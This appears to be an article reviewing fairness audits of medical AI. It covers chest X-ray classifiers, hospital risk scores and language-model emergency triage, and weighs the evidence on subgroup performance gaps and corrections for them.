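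Their other objection concerns the labels. Suppose radiologists often overlook disease in Black patients, so some of their X-rays are wrongly labeled "no finding". A model that copies this mistake will look fair because it matches the labels, while a model that correctly spots the disease will appear to raise false alarms about Black patients. The audit could not detect either problem, because its training and test images came from the same hospitals and had the same kind of labels. This is a reason to doubt the measured rates, but it doesn't explain the audit's main result. Such labels would make a good model appear to raise more false alarms in the neglected groups, and the audit found fewer.

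A later audit by Glocker and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, partly accounted for the threshold problem. They fixed the overall false positive rate at 20% and scored each group by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which partly cancels out a general tendency to flag more or fewer people in one group. For "no finding", the score was still 7–8% lower for women than the average across groups. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it was 11–12% lower for Black patients.

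Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that a higher rate of missed disease harms a group whatever the cause. That is right, but the remedy depends on the cause. A hospital could adjust the thresholds if the groups differ only in how common disease is, but if the labels are wrong, someone has to read the images again.

### A newer model against radiologists

CheXzero, released in 2022, learned from X-rays paired with text from radiologists' reports, whereas the networks in the 2021 audit learned from disease labels. To check for pneumonia, it compares an image with two sentences, one saying the patient has pneumonia and one saying the patient does not, and picks the better match. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested CheXzero on the three American collections and on two others, PadChest from Alicante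 in Spain and VinDr from Hanoi.

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images, using other radiologists' readings as the reference. The model detected fluid around the lungs, cloudy areas in the lungs and a widened centre of the chest at least as well as the three radiologists, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its gaps in underdiagnosis between patient groups were larger than the radiologists' for all three conditions, especially between Black women and white men.

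This is one of the few audits that compare a model with the doctors it might replace. A larger gap alone does not show whether Black women would be worse off with the model, because the gap could grow just from the model doing better for other patients. The sample is also small. Black patients make up about 5% of the full Stanford collection, so a typical set of 666 images would include about 36 of Black patients, perhaps half of them women, and only some would have any given disease. The paper gives p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but these seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamplings of the same images, which cannot make up for the small number of patients.

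The evidence that CheXzero itself works unequally is stronger, because the Boston collection has over 55,000 images of Black patients. There, CheXzero missed disease more often in women, in Black patients and in people aged 18 to 40, and more often still in Black women. The gap between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 was about 20 percentage points. In the Spanish data, the gap between men and women exceeded five points for 31 of 48 findings. Some of the largest gaps there probably reflect very small groups. For breathing tubes in the windpipe, the gap between young and old patients was 100 points, but only 163 images of all ages showed such a tube.

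Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero, which learns from reports, with a conventional model trained on disease labels. The two models had almost the same overall AUC for "no finding" in Boston, at 0.85 and 0.84. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups in Boston, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps at the other hospitals, so neither approach was clearly fairer.

### Finding groups that nobody recorded

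All these audits depend on groups that a hospital has recorded. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for context-defined groups that may be missing from the records. They trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart in an expanded version of the Stanford collection, then searched for kinds of images on which it did badly. The method has five steps.

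1. A separate general-purpose model, CLIP, turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. CLIP learned from ordinary pictures and their captions, not from medical images. A standard statistical method then shortens the list.
2. The researchers add the heart model's own prediction for the image. The true diagnosis plays no part in the grouping, so a hospital could also use the method on new patients.
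3. A clustering algorithm divides 22,263 validation images into 15 groups, so that images in the same group look alike and received similar predictions. The researchers chose the number 15 in advance.
4. The algorithm assigns each of 22,281 test images to its most likely group. The researchers then compare the model's performance in each group with its performance on all other images.
5. To find out what a group has in common, they check whether each recorded attribute, such as sex, age, race, camera position or another disease, is more or less common in the group than outside it. They keep only differences that are statistically significant and reasonably large.

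The 15 groups had between 223 and 4,354 images each. Performance varied more across them than across the 17 groups that Bissoto and colleagues formed from the hospital's records:

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 discovered groups | 61–92% | 10–98% | 0.67–0.89 |
| 17 recorded groups | 80–94% | 39–60% | 0.82–0.88 |
| Recorded groups by sex, age or race | 83–91% | 43–60% | 0.83–0.88 |

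In one discovered group, which contained a high proportion of men and of people with a high body mass index, the model caught only 10% of the enlarged hearts. Sensitivity was 48% for men as a whole and 47% for people with severe obesity, so separate audits by sex and by weight would have found nothing unusual.

However, the table exaggerates the advantage of clustering, because the worst discovered group is partly a product of the method. The algorithm uses the model's predictions to form groups, so it is likely to produce a group of images that the model scored highly. In this group, the model flagged 98% of the enlarged hearts but also 98% of the normal ones. Without it, accuracy ranges from 76% to 92%, hardly a wider spread than for the recorded groups, though sensitivity still ranges from 10% to 77%.

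### How much does prevalence explain?

The share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the discovered groups, and from 10% to 24% across the recorded ones. These differences affect accuracy because the model correctly classifies 94% of normal hearts but only 47% of enlarged ones. If those two rates were the same in every group, accuracy would be about 90% in a group where 8% of patients had an enlarged heart and 65% in one where 61% did. Differences in prevalence could therefore explain most of the spread in accuracy.

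The mix of sick and healthy patients cannot explain all the differences between groups. In one group with many women and many support devices, such as tubes and wires, accuracy was 77%. The published rates imply that about a quarter of these patients had an enlarged heart, and with that mix the expected accuracy is about 82%. Sensitivity also varied far more than it would if only the mix changed. Two groups with many support devices and otherwise similar profiles differed by 24 points in sensitivity.

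Bissoto and colleagues call sensitivity and AUC independent of prevalence, which is true of the formulas, but a well-calibrated model still tends to have higher sensitivity where a disease is more common. AUC is a better test because it needs no threshold. Only the group with the very high scores had an AUC significantly different from that of the other images, possibly because images with similar scores are hard to rank. Much of the variation in sensitivity may therefore come from scores that are too high or too low for a whole group. A hospital could correct this more easily than it could correct a model's inability to tell sick patients from healthy ones.

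### Why camera position and devices stood out

The discovered groups differed most clearly in how the image was taken. Frontal and side views almost always ended up in separate groups, as did the two kinds of frontal view. Support devices also distinguished several groups. Sex had a mild influence on five of the 15 groups, and Pacific Islander was the only racial category notably linked to any group.

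The heart's apparent size depends on the direction of the X-ray beam. For a standard image, the patient stands with their chest against the detector and the beam passes from back to front. When a patient is too ill to stand, staff often take the image from front to back. The heart is then further from the detector and looks bigger, which makes true enlargement harder to judge. The model detected 59% of enlarged hearts in the standard view and 46% in the front-to-back view.

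Support devices can also affect predictions. Patients with tubes, wires or pacemakers are often sicker, so a model can learn to treat the device as a sign of disease. This can produce a performance gap between men and women that has little to do with sex. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Earlier researchers had tried to close the gap by balancing the numbers of men and women, without success. The model was relying on chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which were not equally common in men and women. Balancing the test images by device removed the gap.

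An audit that uses clustering still needs separate results by race, because these findings don't show that race matters less than camera position. Among the recorded groups, results for Black patients and for the standard view differed from the average by similar amounts. Sensitivity was 13 points above average for Black patients and 12 points above for the standard view, while accuracy was three points below average for Black patients and three points above for the standard view. CLIP was trained on everyday pictures, so it readily picks up obvious visual differences such as a side view. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced it with a model trained on medical images, more of the groups were linked to lung disease, and one consisted mainly of older patients.

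*BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found gaps by scanning conditions and demographics when it tested 12 models for finding pancreatic tumours on 85,355 CT scans. Radiographers often inject a dye before a CT scan, and the image depends on how long they wait. Sensitivity was 15–30% lower on scans taken without dye or soon after the injection than on scans taken later, when the dye had reached the veins. The models also did worse for young adults and for some racial minorities. The comparison by race is less certain, because race was missing for nearly two thirds of the scans, and the main score, F1, tends to be lower in groups where tumours are rare.

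### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

Developers can train a model to work more equally across groups, but they usually check the result on patients from the same hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston images and tested them on images from other hospitals. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, with patients grouped by age, race, sex, or sex and race combined. The researchers trained some models in the ordinary way and others with corrections, such as giving more weight to badly served groups or penalising the model for features that reveal a patient's group.

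In Boston, the corrections reduced gaps between groups. An ordinary model for detecting enlarged hearts had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, and the corrected models closed it with little change in overall AUC. For some tasks, though, models with smaller gaps in error rates were less evenly calibrated across groups.

Overall accuracy carried over well to the other hospitals, but fairness often did not. For each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, Yang and colleagues checked whether the models with the smallest gaps between groups in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere. In five combinations the relationship was negative, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The relationship was positive but weak in three combinations and stronger in the other eight. It was almost perfect for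 fluid around the lungs when patients were compared by age.

A separate test of an uncorrected model shows that a gap between men and women can appear when a model is used in a new location. The model was trained at Stanford, where it missed disease equally often in both sexes. In Boston, the rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston was therefore not the best way to get a small gap elsewhere. Models whose internal features revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race had smaller gaps elsewhere on average, so Yang and colleagues suggest selecting models on this basis.

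Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, warn against taking that advice too far. If a model's features contain no information about group membership, it will flag the same share of every group, which forces errors when a disease is more common in one group. The error rates of two groups must then add up to at least the difference in prevalence, so if 20% of one group and 40% of the other are ill, they total at least 20 percentage points. When they removed nearly all information about group membership from a model that predicts income, AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79 and the largest gap in error rates between groups grew from 28 to 40 points.

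The two results are compatible. Parikh and colleagues found that most of the common methods remove much less group information than their users intend, and suggest that the benefits in earlier studies came from removing it incompletely. They also tried matching the features separately among people with and without the outcome. This cut the gap to eight points and kept AUC at 0.86, but such matching generally conflicts with calibration and can amount to levelling down.

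A different kind of correction has since done better at new hospitals. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, generated 565,154 artificial X-rays with similar numbers of men and women and a more even mix of races. They trained a model on these and then on about 66,000 real images from Boston, and compared it with a model trained only on real X-rays. The table shows overall AUC and the underdiagnosis gap between the best and worst groups defined by sex and age.

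| Test images | AUC, real only | AUC, artificial first | Gap, real only | Gap, artificial first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.77 | 0.80 | 61 points | 52 points |
| Stanford | 0.70 | 0.73 | 43 points | 35 points |
| NIH | 0.66 | 0.73 | 35 points | 27 points |
| Alicante | 0.72 | 0.78 | 60 points | 49 points |

Moroianu and colleagues also published results for each group before and after the change. AUC rose in all eight groups defined by sex and age at all four hospitals, so no group had an absolute loss by this measure. In Alicante, the gap in AUC between the best and worst groups widened slightly, from 0.295 to 0.315, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the widening may not be real. The improvement is encouraging, although the remaining gaps in missed disease are very large.

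### Choosing the groups for a correction

Alloula and colleagues found that when a model works worse for women, giving women more weight in training can backfire. In one experiment, the model had to recognise fluid around the lungs. They selected the training images so that patients with a pacemaker usually had fluid and patients without one usually did not. This pattern held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test images, pacemakers and fluid were unrelated.

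Without correction, accuracy fell from 90% on images like those in training to 66% on the test images, because the model had learned to rely on pacemakers. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and fluid directly weakened the misleading link between them, but balancing the numbers of men and women could not help because the link was present in both sexes.

Alloula and colleagues ran similar tests on handwritten digits, photographs of faces and online comments. In each test, one attribute misled the model, like the pacemaker, and a second attribute, like sex, affected how often this happened. The table gives average results across all four tests for two methods that change how much weight each group gets in training. Accuracy and gaps are for the groups defined by the second attribute.

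| Groups used for the correction | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex or its equivalent | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Pacemaker or its equivalent, combined with the outcome | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three attributes combined | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Correcting by sex or its equivalent lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments, which also included two methods that change the model's design. Including the pacemaker in the groups worked best for reducing a gap between men and women, even though the gap had appeared in an audit by sex. The researchers already knew about the one strong misleading pattern in these experiments because they had built it in. A real hospital may not know which pattern is causing a gap, or may not have recorded the attribute behind it.

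Clustering might reveal the missing attribute. Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in the images from their second-worst group. They retrained the heart model to do better on that group, without using pacemaker labels. On 200 test images that other researchers had checked for pacemakers, balanced accuracy for patients with a pacemaker rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, the gain could be due to chance.

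## Hospital risk scores: the wrong target, added data and retraining

Unlike some labels in the chest X-ray collections, the labels in the best-known audit of a hospital risk score were accurate, but they measured the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are used to score about 200 million Americans a year.

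### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model predicts what a patient's care will cost the following year, using a year of insurance claims that include diagnoses, drugs and past costs. It does not use race. The hospital automatically selects patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme and asks doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

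The score predicted cost almost equally accurately for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration only against cost would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with patients' health. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so even a model that predicts spending accurately will give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. All the patients had insurance, so the likely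 causes of the lower spending include work, childcare, poor transport, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped was equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. A real model would be unlikely to reach that figure, because the simulation used illnesses recorded after the score was calculated and only moved places from white patients to Black patients.

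The audit found a gap but cannot show whether the score widened or narrowed it, because it did not compare the score with an earlier model or with how hospitals chose patients before they had one. Doctors did little to correct the gap. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores.

### Changing the target

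Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
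| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost changed the first two measures by about four points each but almost doubled the share of Black patients. The number of places stayed the same, so some white patients with high predicted costs but fewer illnesses would lose theirs. Tax agencies face a similar choice when they decide what a model for selecting audits should predict.

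The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. It counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the gap, though the experiment did not measure whether patients' care improved.

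### Adding records from other hospitals

Few hospitals have enough patients to train a good model on their own records, so developers often add records from elsewhere. The extra records make the model less dependent on chance patterns, but if the added patients differ from the hospital's own, the model can also learn patterns that don't hold at that hospital. Average performance can rise while performance for one group falls, because a single model has to fit everyone and the new records may suit some groups better than others.

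*The Data Addition Dilemma* tested this on models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die. Across its 12 American hospitals, the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53%, and the death rate was 1.9% at one hospital and between 5% and 10% at others. The researchers trained models on 1,500 patients from each hospital and tested them on 400. Adding a second hospital's records raised AUC by 0.08 in one pairing and lowered it by 0.01 in another.

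To decide which records to add, they trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. If it often failed, they treated the hospitals as similar. At hospital 199, adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, but worst-group accuracy fell from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83%.

These swings probably come from a handful of patients. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) used the same 12 hospitals and reports that 96% of patients at hospital 199 are white. A test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients and eight whose race is recorded as "other". In a group of eight, a fall from 75% to 50% means two more mistakes. The worst-served group may also have changed between the two tests. The experiment shows how an average gain could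 hide an absolute loss, but it is weak evidence that such a loss occurred.

### Choosing data to help one group

Tan and colleagues asked whether a hospital could choose extra data to help a particular racial group. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured how accuracy changed for each group. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for the best, middle and worst choice of added hospital.

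| Added hospital | Black patients | "Other" patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

The median changes are smaller than their margins of error, so a typical addition made no clear difference to any group. Some of the spread between best and worst is also chance, because the researchers ranked the hospitals after seeing the results. At hospital 458, adding data from any hospital raised accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but almost always lowered it for "other" patients. That group makes up about 5% of the hospital's patients, or about 21 people in a test set of 400, so a change in one person's prediction can move the group's accuracy by almost five percentage points.

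Tan and colleagues tried three obvious criteria for choosing data: a hospital's proportion of patients from the group, its number of patients from the group, and the similarity of its patients in the group. None reliably predicted whether the group would benefit.

Accuracy tended to improve when the added data brought the share of a group predicted to die closer to the share that died. This link is partly arithmetic, because if a model predicts that 15% of a group will die and only 5% do, at least 10% of its predictions must be wrong. A hospital also needs the group's outcomes to make this comparison, and with those it could measure accuracy directly.

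The researchers also tried recalibrating the models after adding data, and concluded that selecting data carefully and recalibrating generally works best. Their results for Black patients don't support this. The best addition raised accuracy by 4.2 points without recalibration and 3.4 points with it. After the worst addition, recalibration increased the loss from 4.1 to 5.9 points for Black patients and from 3.4 to 13.0 points for "other" patients.

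In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues divided a Boston hospital's admissions into elective, emergency and urgent, and tried all nine ways of adding records from one type to the training data of a model for the same or another type. Overall accuracy rose in four cases, but accuracy for Black patients fell in all four, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Across all nine cases, accuracy for Black patients fell in seven, rose in one and did not change in one.

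This fits the pattern of an absolute loss, but the changes are small and the data included only 17 Black patients with urgent admissions. The evidence for the emergency model is stronger because its data included 2,155 Black patients. Adding more emergency records raised the model's overall accuracy by 0.1 points but lowered its accuracy for Black patients by 1.0 point. The new records came from the same type of admission, so unfamiliar patients can't explain that loss. However, the published figures are inconsistent, because the changes for the separate groups, weighted by group size, imply an overall gain of about 0.7 points rather than 0.1.

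Developers can also give more weight to some of the records they already have. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) weighted patients by race to match a target population, and added indicators for missing data, in a model that predicts which patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. The gap between racial groups in the share of patients flagged fell from 21 to 12 points. But AUC fell from 0.648 to 0.640, and the groups' error rates became less equal, with a ratio comparing them (1 means equality) falling from 0.44 to 0.29. In a second dataset, of insurance claims, the gap in the share flagged grew from 69 to 73 points.

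### Retraining for everyone or for one group

Developers often retrain a model when monitoring shows that its accuracy has fallen. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared retraining for everyone with an update for one group. Using census records rather than hospital data, they trained a model to predict who had public health insurance in Nebraska, where 20% of people did, and applied it in Louisiana, where 40% did. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points.

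Their method, SHIFT, searches for groups for whom a model's accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount, then tests which variables could account for the drop. In the Louisiana data, it found a group containing about half the people, for whom accuracy had fallen by 19.4 points. Many were unemployed or had parents outside the labour force.

The researchers then used 2,000 Louisiana records to update the model in two ways. For the general update, they retrained it on all the variables and applied the new version to everyone. For the targeted update, they combined the old model's prediction with demographic variables and replaced the old prediction only for the group that SHIFT had found. The table shows AUC on another 2,440 people.

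| People tested | Original model | General update | Targeted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Group badly served by the original model | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Group harmed by the general update | not published | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The general update improved the average and helped the group that most needed it, but it ranked people in another group worse than chance would. Singh and colleagues found this other group by running SHIFT again, and report that the original model had worked better for it. That would be an absolute loss, which the targeted update avoided. But the 95% intervals for this group are wide and overlap (0.25 to 0.59 for the general update, 0.47 to 0.84 for the targeted one). A search for the hardest-hit group also tends to pick out groups that did badly by chance. The result is a good reason to check every group after retraining, but it is weak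 evidence of how often such losses happen.

Sometimes the right repair is to correct the data rather than retrain the model. Singh and colleagues also moved a readmission prediction model from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a group that included 42% of patients. The two hospitals had extracted emergency visit counts from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected this, they no longer detected any group in which changes in the mix of patients caused a significant loss of accuracy.

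### Age, sex and race as inputs

The choice of inputs can also harm a group. When Suriyakumar and colleagues added age and sex to the sleep apnea model, errors rose among older women and younger men. They propose two conditions for using such attributes. A group's predictions should be at least as accurate as those from a model that ignores the attributes, and at least as accurate as those the group would get by reporting another group's attributes.

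The sleep apnea model fails the first condition for women over 60, who would get better predictions by withholding their age and sex. Such failures matter most when patients have to disclose something sensitive, as with the Denver HIV Risk Score, which includes questions about sexual practices. Checking the conditions requires training only one extra model, but with six groups it involves 36 comparisons.

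Suriyakumar and colleagues also describe a cause of such losses that adding a separate term for each group cannot fix. A model may give each group its own baseline risk but assume that every other measurement relates to risk in the same way for everyone. If a measurement relates to risk differently in one group, the model can become less accurate for that group while improving for the rest.

Family history of cancer is a measurement of this kind. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the disease within ten years, after adjusting for age. For Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so a reported history had almost no predictive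 value. The likely reason is poorer records for Black participants. They had slightly more cancer than white participants, but fewer of them reported a family history and more said they didn't know.

Zink and colleagues compared a model without race to one that included race and allowed family history to count differently for Black and white people. The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Black people made up 66.1% of the half of participants it ranked as most at risk, compared with 74.4% for the model with race, a difference of about 1,600 Black people in the test data. If doctors used the ranking to decide whom to offer screening, many Black patients would not be offered it if the model left out race.

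AUC hardly changed, at 0.608 for Black participants without race and 0.611 with it, and about 0.61 for white participants either way. An audit based on AUC alone would have missed most of the difference. Removing race slightly lowered the overall AUC too, so this is not a case of an average gain hiding a group loss. The study did not follow anyone through screening, so the harm to patients is a prediction.

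Adding race can also do harm. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) describes a formula for kidney function that raised Black patients' results by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. The correction made their kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. The adjustment in the cancer study was instead based on each group's observed disease rates. Zink and colleagues warn that even this kind of adjustment may not help if the model predicts a biased target. Adding race to the care-management score would have done little for Black patients, because the score already predicted their costs well.

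### When lower accuracy means more benefit

All these comparisons depend on the measure, and accuracy is a poor one when missing a sick patient is much worse than raising a false alarm. Net benefit takes that difference into account. To calculate it for a subgroup, take the number of true positives per patient and subtract the number of false positives per patient, weighted by the odds at the treatment threshold:

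net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

Here TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives in the group, N is the number of people in it, and t is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. If doctors would treat anyone with a risk of at least 10%, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or one to nine, so the benefit of finding one sick patient equals the harm of nine false alarms.

Suppose that a group of 1,000 patients includes 100 with a disease, and a hospital replaces its model:

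| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 40 | 70 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 45 | 180 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 79.0% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 40 − 45/9 = 35 | 70 − 180/9 = 50 |

The new model finds 30 more cases per 1,000 patients but raises 135 more false alarms, so accuracy for the group falls by 10.5 percentage points. The group's net benefit still rises, by the equivalent of finding 15 more sick patients per 1,000 with no extra false alarms. The new model is better for the group as long as finding one case is worth more than avoiding 4.5 false alarms. The same could be true of the intensive-care results. Deaths are rare there, as in the HIV data, so a small fall in accuracy might come from a model that finds more of the patients in danger.

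Ordinary net benefit works well for comparing two models in one group, but less well for comparing groups. If nobody receives treatment, it is zero in every group, even though a group with more disease suffers more. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) therefore multiplies net benefit by the effectiveness of the treatment, then adds the share of the group without the disease. The paper uses the name "subgroup net benefit" only for this adjusted version. A group in which nobody has the disease scores 1.

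They applied it to models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years, using records of 477,558 people in the UK Biobank, a research database. They assumed that doctors would offer a lifestyle programme once a person's predicted risk reached 15%, and that the programme would prevent 58% of cases. The figures are per 10,000 people.

| Group | No programme | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
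|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

Every group gained, and the groups with more diabetes gained most. Leaving ethnicity out of the model lowered the score for Asian patients by 32, more than half their gain, because the model then underestimated their risk. Offering the programme to a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap between Asian and white patients, but only by making both groups worse off than they would have been with no programme, because so many people received an intervention they did not need.

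If places are unlimited, a hospital can use whichever model works best for each group without taking anything from the others, but a limit on places puts the groups in conflict. In a second example, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used a model to choose people for lung cancer scans, which they limited to 3% of the population. Switching from the thresholds that were best overall to those best for the most deprived fifth of people raised that group's score by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the overall score by 0.8.

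## Language models that triage patients: audits that change one word

Hospital risk scores turn a fixed list of measurements into one number. A language model instead reads a description of the patient, so an auditor can edit the description and see whether the model's answer changes. Most of these audits concern triage, the decision about how soon a patient in an emergency department should see a doctor. American hospitals mostly use the five-level Emergency Severity Index, in which level 1 means the patient needs life-saving treatment at once and level 5 means the case is not urgent.

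### One case, two labels

In a paired-vignette audit, researchers give a model two versions of a short written case, or vignette, that differ only in a demographic word, such as "Black" or "White", and compare its decisions. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them identical CVs under different names, and researchers now also use the method to test language models in loan underwriting.

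Both versions of a case describe the same patient, so a difference between the answers can't be explained by a disease being more common in one group, as it could be in the chest X-ray audits. Researchers can also test groups that have few patients at a hospital, because they can put any label on any case.

The simplest result is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes, but it is hard to interpret without the direction of the changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on pairs of cases based on emergency records from Boston, using 9,346 pairs in which the patient's gender and first name differed. The triage level changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Nemotron-3-Super, which changed its answers most often, gave men the less urgent of the two levels slightly more often than it gave it to women. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave women the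 less urgent level 2.15 times as often as men.

Language models also change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a later audit by the same researchers, ran identical prompts repeatedly. One model, Ministral 3, gave a different pain rating in 35% of the repeats. A flip rate below that level would not be evidence of bias. Random changes should favour each version about equally often, so changes that mostly favour one version are better evidence of bias than a high flip rate.

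A paired audit detects whether a model treats otherwise identical descriptions differently. It cannot show which of two decisions was right, or whether the model is equally accurate for real patients from each group, who differ in more than a word. For example, the colorectal cancer model that left out race would pass a paired audit even though it misjudged the risk of both Black and white people. Conversely, when only the patient's gender was changed, the changes in DeepSeek-V3.1's triage levels mostly went against women, yet Young and Matthews found the levels almost equally well calibrated for men and women when they checked them against later hospital admissions.

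### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York ran one of the largest audits of this kind, *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half of the cases were real and half were synthetic.

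The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients labelled high-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients at six to seven times the rate for other groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after a correction for the number of comparisons.

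All of these shifts are towards more care, but they aren't equally useful. An extra scan may find a disease, but a patient with stomach pain gains little from a psychiatric assessment prompted by the word "gay".

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* describes the same test on OpenEvidence, a model that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use every day. Across 100 cases and 20 labels, its answers on triage, testing and treatment were consistent, but its answers on mental health screening differed sharply between labels. This may be because written guidelines cover the first three more fully.

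### Teams of models

Some developers have several models discuss a case before answering, so that individual errors might cancel out. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also removes differences by race. They built 20 teams by combining five models with four communication layouts, and gave every team the same 120 emergency cases from Boston.

Each team has five copies of one model. The copies first answer alone, then revise their answers in two rounds after reading other copies' answers, and a final step combines the results. In one of the four layouts, every copy reads all the others' answers. The other three layouts arrange the copies in a ring, a chain, or a hub with four spokes, so most copies see only one or two other answers.

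All 20 teams rated the Black version of a case more urgent, on average, than the White version. The gap was 0.02 to 0.07 of an urgency level, equivalent to moving two to seven of every 100 patients up one level. The table compares these results with the models' answers before any discussion.

| Model | Levels changed by the race swap, single model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Team gap, range over four layouts |
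|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025–0.042 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039–0.061 |

The differences go in one direction too often to be random. But agreement among 20 teams is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all of them were tested on the same 120 cases and their ratings probably varied on the same borderline patients. The Llama team arranged as a chain rated the Black version more urgent in 22 of 360 comparisons and never rated it less urgent. It ran each case three times, so those 22 could come from as few as eight patients.

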